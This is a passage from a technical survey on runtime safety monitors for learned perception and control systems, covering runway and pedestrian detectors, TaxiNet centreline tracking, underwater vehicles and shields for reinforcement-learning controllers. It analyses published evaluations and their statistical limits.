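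The choice of values can reverse the verdict on a monitor. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car in a city street where a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. The monitor checked the contrast of each image and looked for detections that appeared too suddenly, and any alarm stopped the car. The researchers ran the scenario 53 times with different image faults, such as smoke, sun flare and missing pixels, and evaluated the same monitor in two ways:

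| What counts | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector errors in single images | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

On single images, the monitor caught three-quarters of the errors with little downside. But only 15% of the runs would have ended in an accident, and the monitor prevented half of those accidents while reducing the car's driving time by 80%. An emergency stop ended the run, so one early alarm lost all the remaining driving time. The loss should be smaller in ordinary driving, where images are seldom faulty. The safety gain may be overestimated, because the simulated car stopped instantly and a real car would need some distance to brake.

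Rejecting a correct answer can also be dangerous. In another experiment, Guerin and colleagues studied a drone that chooses an emergency landing site from a camera image. If the monitor rejects every candidate, the drone stops its motors and comes down by parachute wherever it is. The monitor removed about four-fifths of the hazard when the researchers scored each candidate separately, but only about a third when they scored the place where the drone would finally land. The reduction was smaller because the monitor sometimes rejected a good site and left a worse one.

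SMIRK has the same problem, because the car does not brake when its safety cage rejects a correct detection. This would count as a loss of availability under the simple formulas, although the pedestrian is in danger unless the driver reacts. Before using the formulas, engineers need to confirm that the fallback is safe in every situation where an alarm could trigger it.

### Scoring a monitor on the model's errors

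Many published tests measure whether a monitor can separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that tests should instead measure how well a monitor rejects wrong answers, since that is its real task.

Their first objection is that nobody can say exactly where unfamiliarity begins. They brightened a set of test photographs step by step and recorded how often a network classified them correctly:

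| Brightness factor | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 93.7% |
| 2 | 80.4% |
| 3 | 55.2% |
| 4 | 37.9% |

If a tester labels the images at factor 2 as unfamiliar, a monitor scores perfectly by rejecting all of them, even though the network was right on four in five. If the tester labels them as familiar, the monitor scores perfectly by accepting all of them, including the network's mistakes. Whether an answer is correct is much less ambiguous, and developers with labelled images can easily check it.

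Guérin and colleagues then asked how safe a system would be with a perfect detector of unfamiliar images, which they imitated by using the labels. They combined 27 sets of unfamiliar images with two networks. When the unfamiliar images showed new classes of object, the detector still missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most cases, and all the missed errors were on familiar images. It missed a larger share when the images were distorted or had been altered by an attacker, and it also rejected many of the network's correct answers.

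These test sets contained many unfamiliar images, which makes the perfect detector look better than it would in service. Suppose a network classifies 93% of familiar images correctly, and 1 image in 100 shows a new kind of object, which the network always gets wrong. Then 1% of all images are errors on new objects and 6.9% are errors on familiar ones, so a perfect detector of new objects would catch only about 13% of the errors.

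The two ways of scoring also rank real monitors differently. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors in all 54 combinations of image set and network. The box method from *Outside the Box* clearly caught the largest share of the network's errors, but it had no such lead in detecting unfamiliar images. A team that chose its monitor from a ranking for unfamiliar images could therefore choose the wrong one. For every method except boxes, the researchers used the threshold that gave the best F1 score, so the comparison shows what those monitors could achieve with an ideal threshold, which a team would not know in advance.

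The test should still include unfamiliar images, because models make more errors on them. In their survey, Ferreira and colleagues recommend testing the monitor under every threat identified in the safety analysis, since it may catch errors well under one threat and poorly under another. Checks on the operating conditions need a separate evaluation, because their alarms can be correct even when the model's answer is right.

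### Three monitors on a runway detector

Dario and colleagues tested the three kinds of monitor together on the landing system described earlier. The detector was YOLOv5-n, a small object-detection network, and the test set contained 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that had not appeared in training. They counted an image as wrong if the detector missed the runway, reported one in the wrong place or drew a box that overlapped too little with the true one. By this strict standard, the detector was wrong on 20.2% of the images.

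The ODD check used the landing cone, the input check used the four summary properties of the image, and the activation check used boxes. The last two columns below follow from the published figures:

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Images rejected | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD check | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 20.5% | 19.6% |
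| Input check | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19.1% | 19.9% |
| Activation check | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 10.6% | 18.1% |
| ODD and input | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 34.9% | 19.5% |
| ODD and activation | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 27.7% | 17.6% |
| Input and activation | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 27.3% | 18.0% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 40.8% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors rejected about half of the images the model got wrong, but they discarded more than three right answers for each error they caught. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, because the combined gain is close to the sum of the individual gains.

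The last column is less encouraging, because a monitor that rejected 40.8% of images at random would catch 40.8% of the errors, and the three real monitors together caught 48%. The detector was still wrong on 17.7% of the images they accepted. Their combined catch was close to the sum of their separate catches, but this is weak evidence that the checks complement each other, since random monitors would also catch largely different errors from one another. Only the activation check did clearly better than chance. Its alarms were nearly twice as likely to be right as random rejections.

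Some of the ODD check's false alarms were images from outside the landing cone, where the system is not supposed to operate. The formula counts rejecting such an image as a false alarm if the detector was right about it. This does not explain the false alarms from the input and activation checks. However, Dario and colleagues deliberately used a simple input check to illustrate their framework, so a more refined one might do better.

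In a second experiment, they damaged the test images in five ways at three strengths. The ODD check could not react, because the aircraft's recorded position stayed the same. Four of the 15 cases show how much the results varied:

| Damage | Errors without a monitor | Input check: gain / hazard / cost | Activation check: gain / hazard / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, mild | 0.319 | 0.319 / 0.000 / 0.679 | 0.039 / 0.280 / 0.114 |
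| Fog, mild | 0.242 | 0.089 / 0.153 / 0.311 | 0.050 / 0.192 / 0.076 |
| Frosted blur, medium | 0.386 | 0.060 / 0.327 / 0.134 | 0.062 / 0.326 / 0.108 |
| Brightness, strong | 0.605 | 0.605 / 0.000 / 0.395 | 0.204 / 0.401 / 0.098 |

With mild Gaussian noise, the input check left no hazard, but only because it rejected 99.8% of the images, including nearly all the ones the detector got right. The activation check caught about one error in eight. Only 25% of the answers it flagged were wrong, compared with 32% of all answers, so random rejection would have worked better. This is probably because noise makes the detector miss runways entirely, which this check cannot catch.

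The input check was not reliable against every kind of damage either. Medium frosted blur nearly doubled the detector's error share compared with undamaged images, but the check caught less than a sixth of the errors. A team that tested only Gaussian noise and strong changes in brightness would have concluded that the input check catches every dangerous image.

Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable for damaged images, because such damage is rare in practice. They are more concerned about the rejection of ordinary images, and conclude that the availability achieved with these monitors is still "insufficient for deployment in safety-critical systems".

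### Whether published results carry over

Other monitors besides the runway ones have also come close to chance in an independent test. *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Arlat and colleagues, 2021) compared three monitors on 79 datasets, using the small image classifier LeNet. Each method had come out best in the paper that introduced it, but in the benchmark the monitors were no more accurate than one that raised alarms at random. On familiar images, adding a monitor lowered overall performance. The result covers only three methods and an old, simple network, so it does not show that monitors for modern detectors are useless. But it is a good reason to repeat every published test on the model that a team plans to use.

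*OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) evaluated about 40 methods for detecting unfamiliar images on four benchmarks. No method was consistently better than the others, and the rankings changed considerably from one dataset to the next. The rankings are also weak evidence of which method would catch the most errors, because they measure how well each method detects unfamiliar images.

*ReAP* (2026) found similar variation when it tested seven failure monitors on three real-robot tasks. It reported balanced accuracy, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. FIPER scored 0.513 on folding cloth, the lowest of the seven, and 0.800 on picking up cubes, where it tied for first. The paper's own new method came first or tied for first on all three tasks, but it still needs the same kind of independent test that the older methods received.

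### How much a test can prove

If a monitor's true miss rate is *p* and a test contains *n* independent errors, the probability that the monitor catches them all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When it does catch them all, setting this probability to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper limit on the miss rate of about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. A monitor that catches all 3,000 errors in a test could still have a miss rate as high as 1 in 1,000. If it misses one, the team needs about 4,740 errors in the test to support the same limit.

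Only inputs on which the model fails count towards *n*. If the model errs once in 1,000 independent inputs, developers need about 3 million inputs to collect 3,000 errors. Simulating faults produces errors faster, but the limit then applies to the simulated mixture of errors, and developers must separately justify that this mixture resembles the one on the road. False alarms are much easier to measure, because the model answers correctly on almost every ordinary input, and all of those inputs can be used for the test.

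The published tests are far too small to support such claims. In the simulated city street, about eight runs would have ended in an accident, and the monitor prevented about four. Even if the runs were independent, the true share of accidents the monitor prevents could be anywhere from 16% to 84%. The runway test contained about 450 wrong images, so even catching all of them would have shown only that the miss rate was below about 0.7%.

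Even that limit would be too optimistic, because there were on average 28 images of each runway. If a monitor catches an error in one image, it will probably catch the same error in the next, nearly identical one. Statisticians estimate the number of independent cases with this formula:

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *m* is the number of images per scene and *ρ* is the correlation between the results for two images of the same scene. Suppose a team has 3,000 wrong images from 75 encounters, with 40 images each. If *ρ* is 0.5, these images are equivalent to about 146 independent cases, and the upper limit on the miss rate rises from 0.1% to about 2%. Recording more images per second would increase *n* but add almost no evidence.

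Near-duplicates do more harm when they are in both the tuning and test data, so developers should put all the data from any one runway, drive or location in the same set.

The length of a test run can also reveal whether it failed. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) reports an example from LIBERO-Spatial, a set of simulated robot tasks. A run stops as soon as the robot succeeds, whereas a failed run continues to the time limit. Successful runs had a median of 13 planning steps and failed runs 28, and the number of steps alone separated the two groups perfectly. A monitor judged by its highest score over the whole run could look good only because failed runs give it more time to reach a high score. The paper therefore compares, at each step, only the runs still in progress. This resembles real use, where the monitor has to judge a run without knowing how long it will last.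 But the successful runs still in progress at a late step are unusually slow, so the result does not apply to all runs.

A team needs separate images for choosing the threshold and for the final test. A monitor that misses 3% of errors has about a 5% chance of catching every error in a test with 100 independent errors. If the team tries 20 such monitors on separate sets of 100 errors, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is about 62%. Trying 20 thresholds on the same 100 errors makes a perfect score by luck less likely, because the results are related, but the best score is still likely to overstate how well the monitor works.

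Developers avoid this by keeping three sets of data apart: one for building the monitor, one for choosing the threshold and persistence rule, and one for the final test. If they change the monitor because of the final test's result, the test images have become tuning data, and the new version needs a fresh test set.

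## How system complexity makes monitoring harder

A network that performs well on individual test images may still cause problems in a complete system. Six things make monitoring harder: high-dimensional inputs, several learned components in a chain, feedback through the physical world, an open environment, a supplier's model whose internals are hidden, and limited computing power. An aircraft that uses a camera to follow the centreline of a taxiway or runway illustrates most of them.

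TaxiNet, Boeing's experimental system for this task, uses the network that the aircraft's own shadow confused in the VerifAI simulations. The network estimates the cross-track error and the heading error from each image. The cross-track error, called the offset below, is the aircraft's distance from the centreline, and the heading error is the angle between the aircraft and the line. A conventional controller uses both estimates to steer.

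### Two numbers instead of an image

Each colour image has 360 by 200 pixels with three values each, or 216,000 values in total, whereas a rule about the aircraft's position needs only one or two numbers. Such a rule also covers more causes of failure. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) describes an aircraft taxiing at 25 knots on a wet runway at dusk. A controller malfunction or hidden markings can take the aircraft too far from the centreline and then off the side of the runway. A check on the image might reveal the hidden markings but not the faulty controller, whereas a limit on the distance from the centreline works for both.

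Published limits on the aircraft's offset from the centreline differ. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, set the limit at 8 metres because the aircraft leaves the taxiway beyond that. They also limit the heading error to 35 degrees, because the aircraft is hard to manoeuvre at larger angles. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) allows an offset of 2 metres. The stricter limit leaves time to react. At 25 knots, an aircraft pointing 5 degrees away from the centreline drifts sideways at 1.1 m/s, so it takes about 5 seconds to get from 2 metres to 8.

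Both limits apply to the true offset, which the aircraft has to measure somehow. The network's own estimate is no use for this, since its errors are what the monitor has to catch. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, presents a solution that Collins Aerospace demonstrated on a Boeing taxiing platform. His list of things to monitor matches the places described earlier: the network's inputs, internal activations and outputs, and the state of the whole system, here the aircraft's position. The demonstration relies mainly on the position, and three of its four monitors estimate the offset without the network:

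| Monitor | Method | When the system uses it |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up measured velocity | Preferred |
| Computer vision | Finds the line by conventional edge and pattern detection | If GPS is missing or less accurate; also corrects the GPS position |
| Inertial | Adds up measured acceleration | If both of the others are missing; starts from their best estimate |
| Network confidence | Checks whether the input resembles the training data | To allow recovery after an intervention |

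The order makes sense because errors accumulate. A constant velocity error of 0.05 m/s shifts the calculated position by 3 metres in a minute, and a constant acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² shifts it by 18 metres. The vision monitor does not drift this way, but like the network, it needs visible markings. If skid marks cover the line, both may be wrong at once.

The system can order the aircraft to travel at normal speed, slow down or halt. Its choice depends on the aircraft's current position and where it would come to rest. Suppose the aircraft is 5 metres from the line, points 5 degrees away from it and brakes at 2 m/s² without steering. At 25 knots it needs 41 metres to stop and ends up 8.6 metres from the line, which is off the taxiway. At half that speed it ends up 5.9 metres from the line. Slowing down early can therefore avoid a halt on the runway and gives the network time to improve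 its estimate.

The engineers tested the monitors with two badly trained networks. One had learned only from morning images and steered the aircraft at 4 pm, and the other had learned only from afternoon images and steered at noon. The monitors intervened in both cases and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer gives no rates of missed violations or unnecessary stops, so the demonstration shows that the design can work but not how reliable it is.

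Cofer also asks whether engineers can always build monitors and a backup that are simpler to verify than the network. They can for the centreline, because GPS and inertial sensors measure the same quantity that the network estimates. The braking car, however, has no sensor that directly measures whether an object is a pedestrian.

### Errors that lead to more errors

The aircraft's movement determines what the camera sees next, so one wrong estimate can make the next one more likely. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, divided the offset into five ranges and measured how often TaxiNet chose the right one on 11,108 images:

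| True position | Right range |
|---|---|
| Far left | 25% |
| Left | 37% |
| Centre | 84% |
| Right | 66% |
| Far right | 36% |

The researchers attribute the network's good result near the centreline to training data that mostly show an aircraft following the line. If an error steers the aircraft away from the line, it reaches positions where the network is less accurate. Test images taken only near the centreline would not reveal this, so developers also need images from the positions that errors lead to.

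The same paper adds a guard, a set of rules on neuron values that predict an error of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. If an image fails the check, the system takes another, and it aborts after a set number of failures in a row. The guard raised the share of headings in the right range from 70% to 76% and lowered the calculated probability of leaving the taxiway. It rejected 18% of the images, which included 34% of the heading errors. That is about twice as many errors as random rejection would have caught, but the guard still missed most of them.

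The paper also calculates a very small probability of an abort. Its model treats repeated images as independent, so ten failures in a row would occur about 3 times in 100 million. On a real taxiway, failures would tend to persist from one image to the next, so aborts would be more common.

### Deriving what the network may report

Feedback can also make an error harmless. If the network misjudges the position but the controller still gives the right command, nothing goes wrong. *Assumption Generation* uses this to derive a property for the network's outputs from the rest of the system:

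1. Engineers build a simplified model of the controller and the aircraft, without the camera or the network.
2. They check that the aircraft stays within its limits if every estimate is right. If it does not, the fault is in the controller or its interaction with the aircraft.
3. They let the estimates take any value, and an algorithm finds the sequences of estimates that could lead to a violation.
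4. The remaining sequences form the weakest assumption, meaning the least strict condition on the estimates that still guarantees safety.
5. During operation, a monitor compares the network's outputs with this assumption and aborts at the first estimate that it excludes.

In the smallest version, the model divides the offset into left, centre (within 2.7 metres) and right, and the heading into left, straight (within about 12 degrees) and right. Here is one possible run:

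| True state | Network's estimate | Command | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre, straight | Centre, pointing left | Turn right | Aircraft is right of centre and points right |
| Right, pointing right | Centre, pointing right | Turn left | Aircraft straightens out, although the estimate was wrong |
| Right, pointing right | Centre, straight | Go straight on | Aircraft would leave the taxiway, so the monitor aborts |

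The last two rows are alternatives. The network underestimates the offset in both, but only the error in the last row is dangerous. A monitor that checked each estimate separately could not identify the dangerous error, because "centre, straight" is a good estimate at the start of a run, so the monitor has to store the sequence of estimates.

Such a monitor has only 7 states with three offset ranges and 301 with 101 ranges, compared with 92,709 for the model of the controller and aircraft. Computing the larger monitor took 82 seconds on a laptop, and engineers do it only once, before operation. The method needs no training data or access to the network's internals, so it also works with a supplier's sealed model.

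The guarantee covers every possible error of the network, but it depends on the model of the rest of the system. In this model, the aircraft responds to each command in only one way, so the monitor can in effect work out the true position from the starting point and the commands. A real aircraft may slide on a wet surface, which would make the monitor's position wrong. The monitor might then accept an estimate that takes the aircraft off the taxiway. An independent position sensor would help, and Păsăreanu and colleagues allow for one where available.

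The method also makes the system less available. Using measured error rates, Păsăreanu and colleagues found that the probability of an abort approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network. At the error rates they published for one network, about 8% of runs would abort by the second estimate. A team using the method would need a mild fallback, such as slowing down, or a much better network.

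### Several learned components

The taxiing system has one learned component, and Păsăreanu and colleagues leave systems with several to future work. An underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline has three. One detects obstacles in sonar images, another estimates the position of the pipeline and a third steers. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, start from a mathematical proof that the vehicle neither loses the pipeline nor hits an obstacle. The proof rests on assumptions, and the monitor estimates whether they still hold:

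- **A1:** The vehicle's current state is one that the proof covers.
- **A2:** The vehicle responds to commands as the model predicts.
- **A3:** The error in the distance to an obstacle stays within a bound.
- **A4:** The error in the distance and heading to the pipeline stays within a bound.
- **A5:** The detector misses no obstacle.
- **A6:** The detector reports no obstacle that is not there.

A1, A2 and A4 always matter. A3 and A6 also matter when the detector reports an obstacle, and A5 matters when it reports none. (The paper's formula swaps A5 and A6, which contradicts the paper's explanation.) Leaving out assumptions that are currently irrelevant avoids needless alarms.

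Nobody can observe most of these assumptions directly, so each gets a monitor that estimates the probability that it holds. The system then has to combine the estimates. Suppose two assumptions hold with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8:

| How the failures are related | Both hold | At least one holds |
|---|---|---|
| They coincide as often as possible | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| They are independent | 0.72 | 0.98 |
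| They never coincide | 0.70 | 1.00 |

If the proof needs both assumptions and murky water tends to break them together, multiplying their probabilities underestimates the chance that both hold, which causes extra alarms. The same mistake is more dangerous when one sensor is a backup for another. Engineers who assume that the two fail independently would expect both to fail in 2% of cases, but the true figure could be 10%. So before engineers combine monitors, they need data on how often the monitored assumptions fail together, which separate tests of each component cannot provide.

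*Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) developed the idea into a framework. It studies several ways of combining the estimates, including the product and a weighted average, and treats the assumptions as conditionally independent. It proves limits on calibration error for both the product and the weighted average, but a limit on overconfidence only for the product. An average is riskier because it can exceed the highest possible probability that both assumptions hold, as it does in the example above, where equal weights give 0.85.

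In tests on an underwater vehicle and on the mountain car, a standard control problem, the combined monitors were better calibrated than the individual ones and predicted safety violations. But a broken assumption does not always lead to an accident. If engineers can prove safety only for a noiseless sensor, that assumption will nearly always be false in practice and the monitor will raise constant alarms.

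A chain also produces intermediate results that a monitor can compare. The landing system in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) detects several features in the image, estimates an uncertainty for each and calculates the aircraft's position from them. It checks the features with a method adapted from the one GPS receivers use to detect a faulty satellite signal. If the features do not fit a single position within their expected errors, at least one of them is probably wrong. An error that shifts all the features consistently would pass the check.

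### An open environment

No list of operating conditions is complete, and weather, light and dirt combine in too many ways to test them all. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, by He and Schumann, describes two NASA programs used to address this problem. SYSAI looks for the limits of safe operation at design time, and R2U2 checks those limits while the aircraft moves.

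SYSAI runs a simulation, fits a statistical model to the results and uses that model to choose the next run. It concentrates on conditions near the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour. This matters because each simulated run along the runway takes about 3 minutes, so 1,000 runs take 50 hours. R2U2 then evaluates rules in temporal logic, many of them with limits from SYSAI:

| Rule | Data |
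|---|---|
| The aircraft starts in a position and direction from which simulated runs stayed within 40 feet of the line | Navigation system |
| The aircraft is not far right of the line and pointing right for more than 10 seconds | Network's two estimates |
| The estimates neither freeze nor jump | Rate of change of the estimates |
| The system operates only between 9 am and 2.30 pm | Clock |
| If dirt covers certain parts of the image, a second network takes over | Position of the blocked area |
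| The system does not keep switching back and forth | Record of earlier switches |

The time limit comes from the simulations. The network was trained on images taken at 9 am, and its performance fell after 2 pm, again because of the aircraft's shadow. The time of day is easy to monitor but is a crude proxy for the shadow, which also depends on the season, the cloud cover and the direction of the runway. A rule based on the sun's position and the cloud cover would match the cause better, but it would need more data.

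The dirt rule switches between the two networks because they have different weaknesses. The first is better overall but fails if dirt covers certain places on the lens. The second is less accurate but also less sensitive to dirt, so switching to it keeps the aircraft moving where a simpler design would stop it. If neither network is good enough, a verified fallback takes over.

Some rules, including the one about pointing right, use the network's own estimates, so that rule raises no alarm if the network wrongly places the aircraft on the centreline. The 10-second limit suits only slow taxiing, because an aircraft moving at 25 knots and heading 5 degrees off the centreline would drift 11 metres in that time. He and Schumann do not report how often the monitor misses a danger or raises a false alarm. Simulations also cannot reveal conditions the simulator leaves out.

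### Suppliers and small computers

The remaining difficulties come more from how companies buy and build these systems than from the task itself. *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2023) is based on interviews with ten people about these difficulties. Eight worked at five companies, mostly in the car and telecommunications industries, and two were academics with industry experience. The study identified 17 challenges in six groups.

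Five interviewees struggled to define what a monitor should measure and what limits to set. For example, they did not know how high a confidence score had to be for them to trust a classification. Heyn and colleagues recommend first relating the score to measured performance.

Four interviewees in Heyn and colleagues' study said that they could not see inside the model. One explained, "we have a supplier and they don't want to tell us". Without access, engineers cannot use rules that check neuron activations, such as TaxiNet's guard, or trace how a fault inside the model develops into a failure. They have to monitor properties of the inputs, the outputs or the whole system instead. Heyn and colleagues advise companies to avoid contracts that protect the supplier's intellectual property so strictly that engineers cannot inspect the model.

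Computing power limits the choice further. One interviewee said that a car has little to spare and that a monitor may need its own small device. The monitors in this section differ greatly in what they require:

- R2U2 needs very little computing power compared with the network, and engineers can move it to a separate programmable chip. It reads its signals once per second, which is cheap but means that an aircraft at 25 knots travels 13 metres between readings.
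- TaxiNet's guard uses neuron values that the network calculates anyway.
- A second network, or an ensemble like those described earlier, adds at least one more full calculation per image.

A monitor must also finish on time in the worst case, not just on average. If it shares a computer with the network, engineers have to show that the network cannot delay it or overwrite its memory. On a small computer, a simple rule applied to existing signals may be the only practical choice, even if a monitor that needs more computation would catch more errors.

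Another interviewee objected to making the monitor solely responsible for safety. Heyn and colleagues agree and suggest dividing the safety requirements between the model and the monitor, which might make the monitor lighter and less restrictive. Their study shows which problems occur but not how common they are, because it is small and the quotations about suppliers, computing power and lost performance all come from one interviewee.

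Interviewees found little help in the safety standards they used, such as ISO 26262. That complaint is less justified now that ISO/PAS 8800 supplements ISO 26262. But companies may not have changed how they work, and the new standard doesn't give them access to a supplier's model or more computing power.

### From an easy case to a hard one

| System | What makes monitoring harder | Property | Data |
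|---|---|---|---|
| Factory robot that stops for any obstacle | Very little | Braking distance is shorter than the distance to the obstacle | Laser and speed |
| Aircraft following a centreline | Images, feedback, changing light | Predicted offset at standstill stays below the limit | GPS, inertial sensors, conventional line detection |
| Underwater vehicle following a pipeline | Three learned components, murky water | The assumptions behind the safety proof probably still hold | Calibrated confidence for each assumption, response to commands |
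| City car with a supplier's pedestrian detector and a small computer | All six difficulties | Camera and radar do not disagree for longer than a set time | Detector outputs, radar and speed |

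## Monitoring reinforcement-learned controllers and models that keep learning

Most of the monitors described so far check a deep network that learned from labelled images. Other learning methods give a monitor different information to work with:

| Method | What a monitor can use | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model or small decision tree | The rule itself, which a person can read | The rule may be too simple for the task |
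| Gaussian process | A variance for each prediction | The variance depends on assumptions that developers chose |
| Deep network trained on labelled data | Proxy signals such as activations, confidence and consistency | Nobody can observe during operation whether an answer is correct |
| Controller trained by reinforcement learning | States, actions, rewards and often estimates of future reward | An input has no single correct action |

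A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, so a monitor can raise an alarm when one sensor accounts for almost all of the output. A Gaussian process predicts a value and a variance, which grows with distance from the training data. The variance is only as reliable as the assumptions behind it. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) notes this limit for a reinforcement learning method whose safety guarantees rest on a Gaussian process.

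Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and reward, producing a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each state. Suppose a car travelling at 15 m/s sees a red light 60 metres ahead. It can brake gently at once, at about 1.9 m/s², or wait until the light is 30 metres away and brake at about 3.8 m/s². Both policies stop the car in time, and even afterwards nobody could label either braking or waiting as the correct first action.

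The property therefore has to cover a sequence of states and actions, for example that the car never crosses the line while the light is red. But the violation appears only at the line, several seconds after the decision that made it unavoidable. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) makes the same point with a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before anyone could detect that it is falling. According to *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022), conventional enforcement methods change a system's behaviour only when the trace would start to violate the property, which may be too late for a learned controller.

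### Shielding a water tank

A shield is a monitor that prevents a controller from taking actions after which safety can no longer be guaranteed. Engineers build one in three steps:

1. They write a simplified model of the environment, which lists everything that could happen after each action.
2. An algorithm finds all the states from which some way of acting keeps the system safe forever, whatever the environment does within the model. It treats the problem as a game in which the environment tries to cause a violation.
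3. During operation, the shield permits only actions that are certain to lead to another of these states.

The Simplex architecture also switches before it is too late to prevent a safety violation, but it relies on one particular fallback controller. A shield accounts for every possible sequence of later actions, so it can restrict the learned controller less.

Alshiekh and colleagues work through the method for a hot water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. With the valve open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out. To limit wear, the valve has to keep each new setting for at least three seconds. If the shield works in whole litres and must keep the level between 1 and 99, it needs these rules:

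| Action | Worst case | When the shield permits it |
|---|---|---|
| Open the valve | The level rises by 6 litres in three seconds | At 93 litres or less |
| Close the valve | The level falls by 3 litres in three seconds | At 4 litres or more |
| Keep it open for another second | The level rises by 2 litres | At 97 litres or less |
| Keep it closed for another second | The level falls by 1 litre | At 2 litres or more |

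The first two limits come from Alshiekh and colleagues, and the other two follow from the same flow rates. Within these limits, the controller can learn to save energy. Learning is needed because nobody knows how the heater's consumption depends on the water level. The shield needs no information about the heater, so its model can stay small (the game for the tank has 602 states).

A shield can act before or after the controller chooses an action. A pre-shield gives the controller a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-shield checks the chosen action and replaces it if it is unsafe. Post-shields also work with finished controllers that can't be retrained.

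When a post-shield replaces an unsafe action during training, developers can either punish the controller for choosing that action or credit the choice with the reward that the replacement earned. In the second case, the controller has no reason to avoid unsafe choices, because the shield always corrects them. Alshiekh and colleagues keep the shield on after training in both cases, since even punishment does not guarantee that the finished policy never chooses an unsafe action.

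### When the model of the environment is wrong

Suppose the water pressure rises and 3 litres per second flow into the tank. The shield still lets the controller open the valve at 93 litres, and three seconds later the level would be 102 litres. The proof covers only the flow rates in the model. The game that produces the shield counts any behaviour outside the model as a win for the controller, so the shield is not designed to handle what happens next.

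However, the model can also be used to monitor its own assumptions. It implies that the level never rises by more than 2 litres in a second. If the level rises from 93 to 96 litres in a second, the assumption is false, and the monitor can raise an alarm about 1.3 seconds before the overflow. Closing the valve immediately would keep the level at 96 but break the rule about wear. Engineers need to decide beforehand which of the two rules takes priority.

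Some methods measure disturbances during operation and adjust the safety limits to them, so the limits do not always have to be strict. However, Könighofer and colleagues warn that a sudden increase in the disturbance leads to temporarily unsafe behaviour. Another option is to generate the model automatically, as the tool in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does from a simulated grid world with lava and slippery ground. The user does not have to write or inspect the model, which avoids copying mistakes, but if the real ground is more slippery than the simulated ground, the shield has the same error as the simulator.

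### Shields that tolerate some risk

A probabilistic shield blocks an action if the probability of staying safe afterwards is below a threshold. A shield that allowed only actions certain to be safe could block every action on slippery ground, where each may carry some risk. Könighofer and colleagues report that probabilistic shields with a limited lookahead produced the safest controllers then available for Atari games.

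Developers usually have to estimate the probabilities from data. If a robot has tried an action 100 times without slipping, the simplest estimate of the risk is zero, but a 95% confidence interval reaches up to 3.6%. If the model contains 1,000 such probabilities and developers divide the permitted 5% error equally among them, the upper limit rises to about 10%.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared shields built on simple estimates with shields built on the worst case within such intervals, using three simulated environments and 10 to 20,000 samples for each state-action pair. With small or moderate numbers of samples, the shields based on simple estimates often failed to reach the required safety level. The worst-case shields reached it but earned less reward, and with very few samples the researchers sometimes could not build one. They tested each trained controller in only 15 runs,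 so the theory supports the safety claim better than the measured rates do.

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) estimate the probabilities while the controller learns and recalculate the shield from time to time. They tested the effect of the lookahead, the number of future steps the shield considers. In "crossroads", the controller chooses between two 100-step roads, one safe and the other risky but more rewarding. In "gravity", it collects rewards near a gravity well that can pull it in. They normally counted an action as safe if the estimated risk within the lookahead was at most 5%.

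| Lookahead | Crossroads: unsafe runs | Crossroads: reward | Gravity: unsafe runs | Gravity: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 steps | 40.1% | 9.57 | 47.1% | 24.61 |
| 25 steps | 40.1% | 9.57 | 21.5% | 22.16 |
| 75 steps | 40.1% | 9.57 | 6.9% | 13.55 |
| 100 steps | 0.0% | 5.12 | 4.0% | 8.27 |
| 200 steps | 0.0% | 5.12 | 1.5% | 1.24 |

On the crossroads, using a shield with a lookahead of 75 steps was no safer than using no shield. Engineers therefore have to derive the lookahead from the longest delay between a decision and the harm it causes.

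Even a long lookahead did not always keep the risk below 5%. In a simulation of two aircraft on crossing paths, about 8% of runs were unsafe with a lookahead of 200 steps. One general reason is that this kind of shield does not account for the risk the controller has already taken. If each of five successive stretches of a run carries a risk of 5%, the total risk is about 23%.

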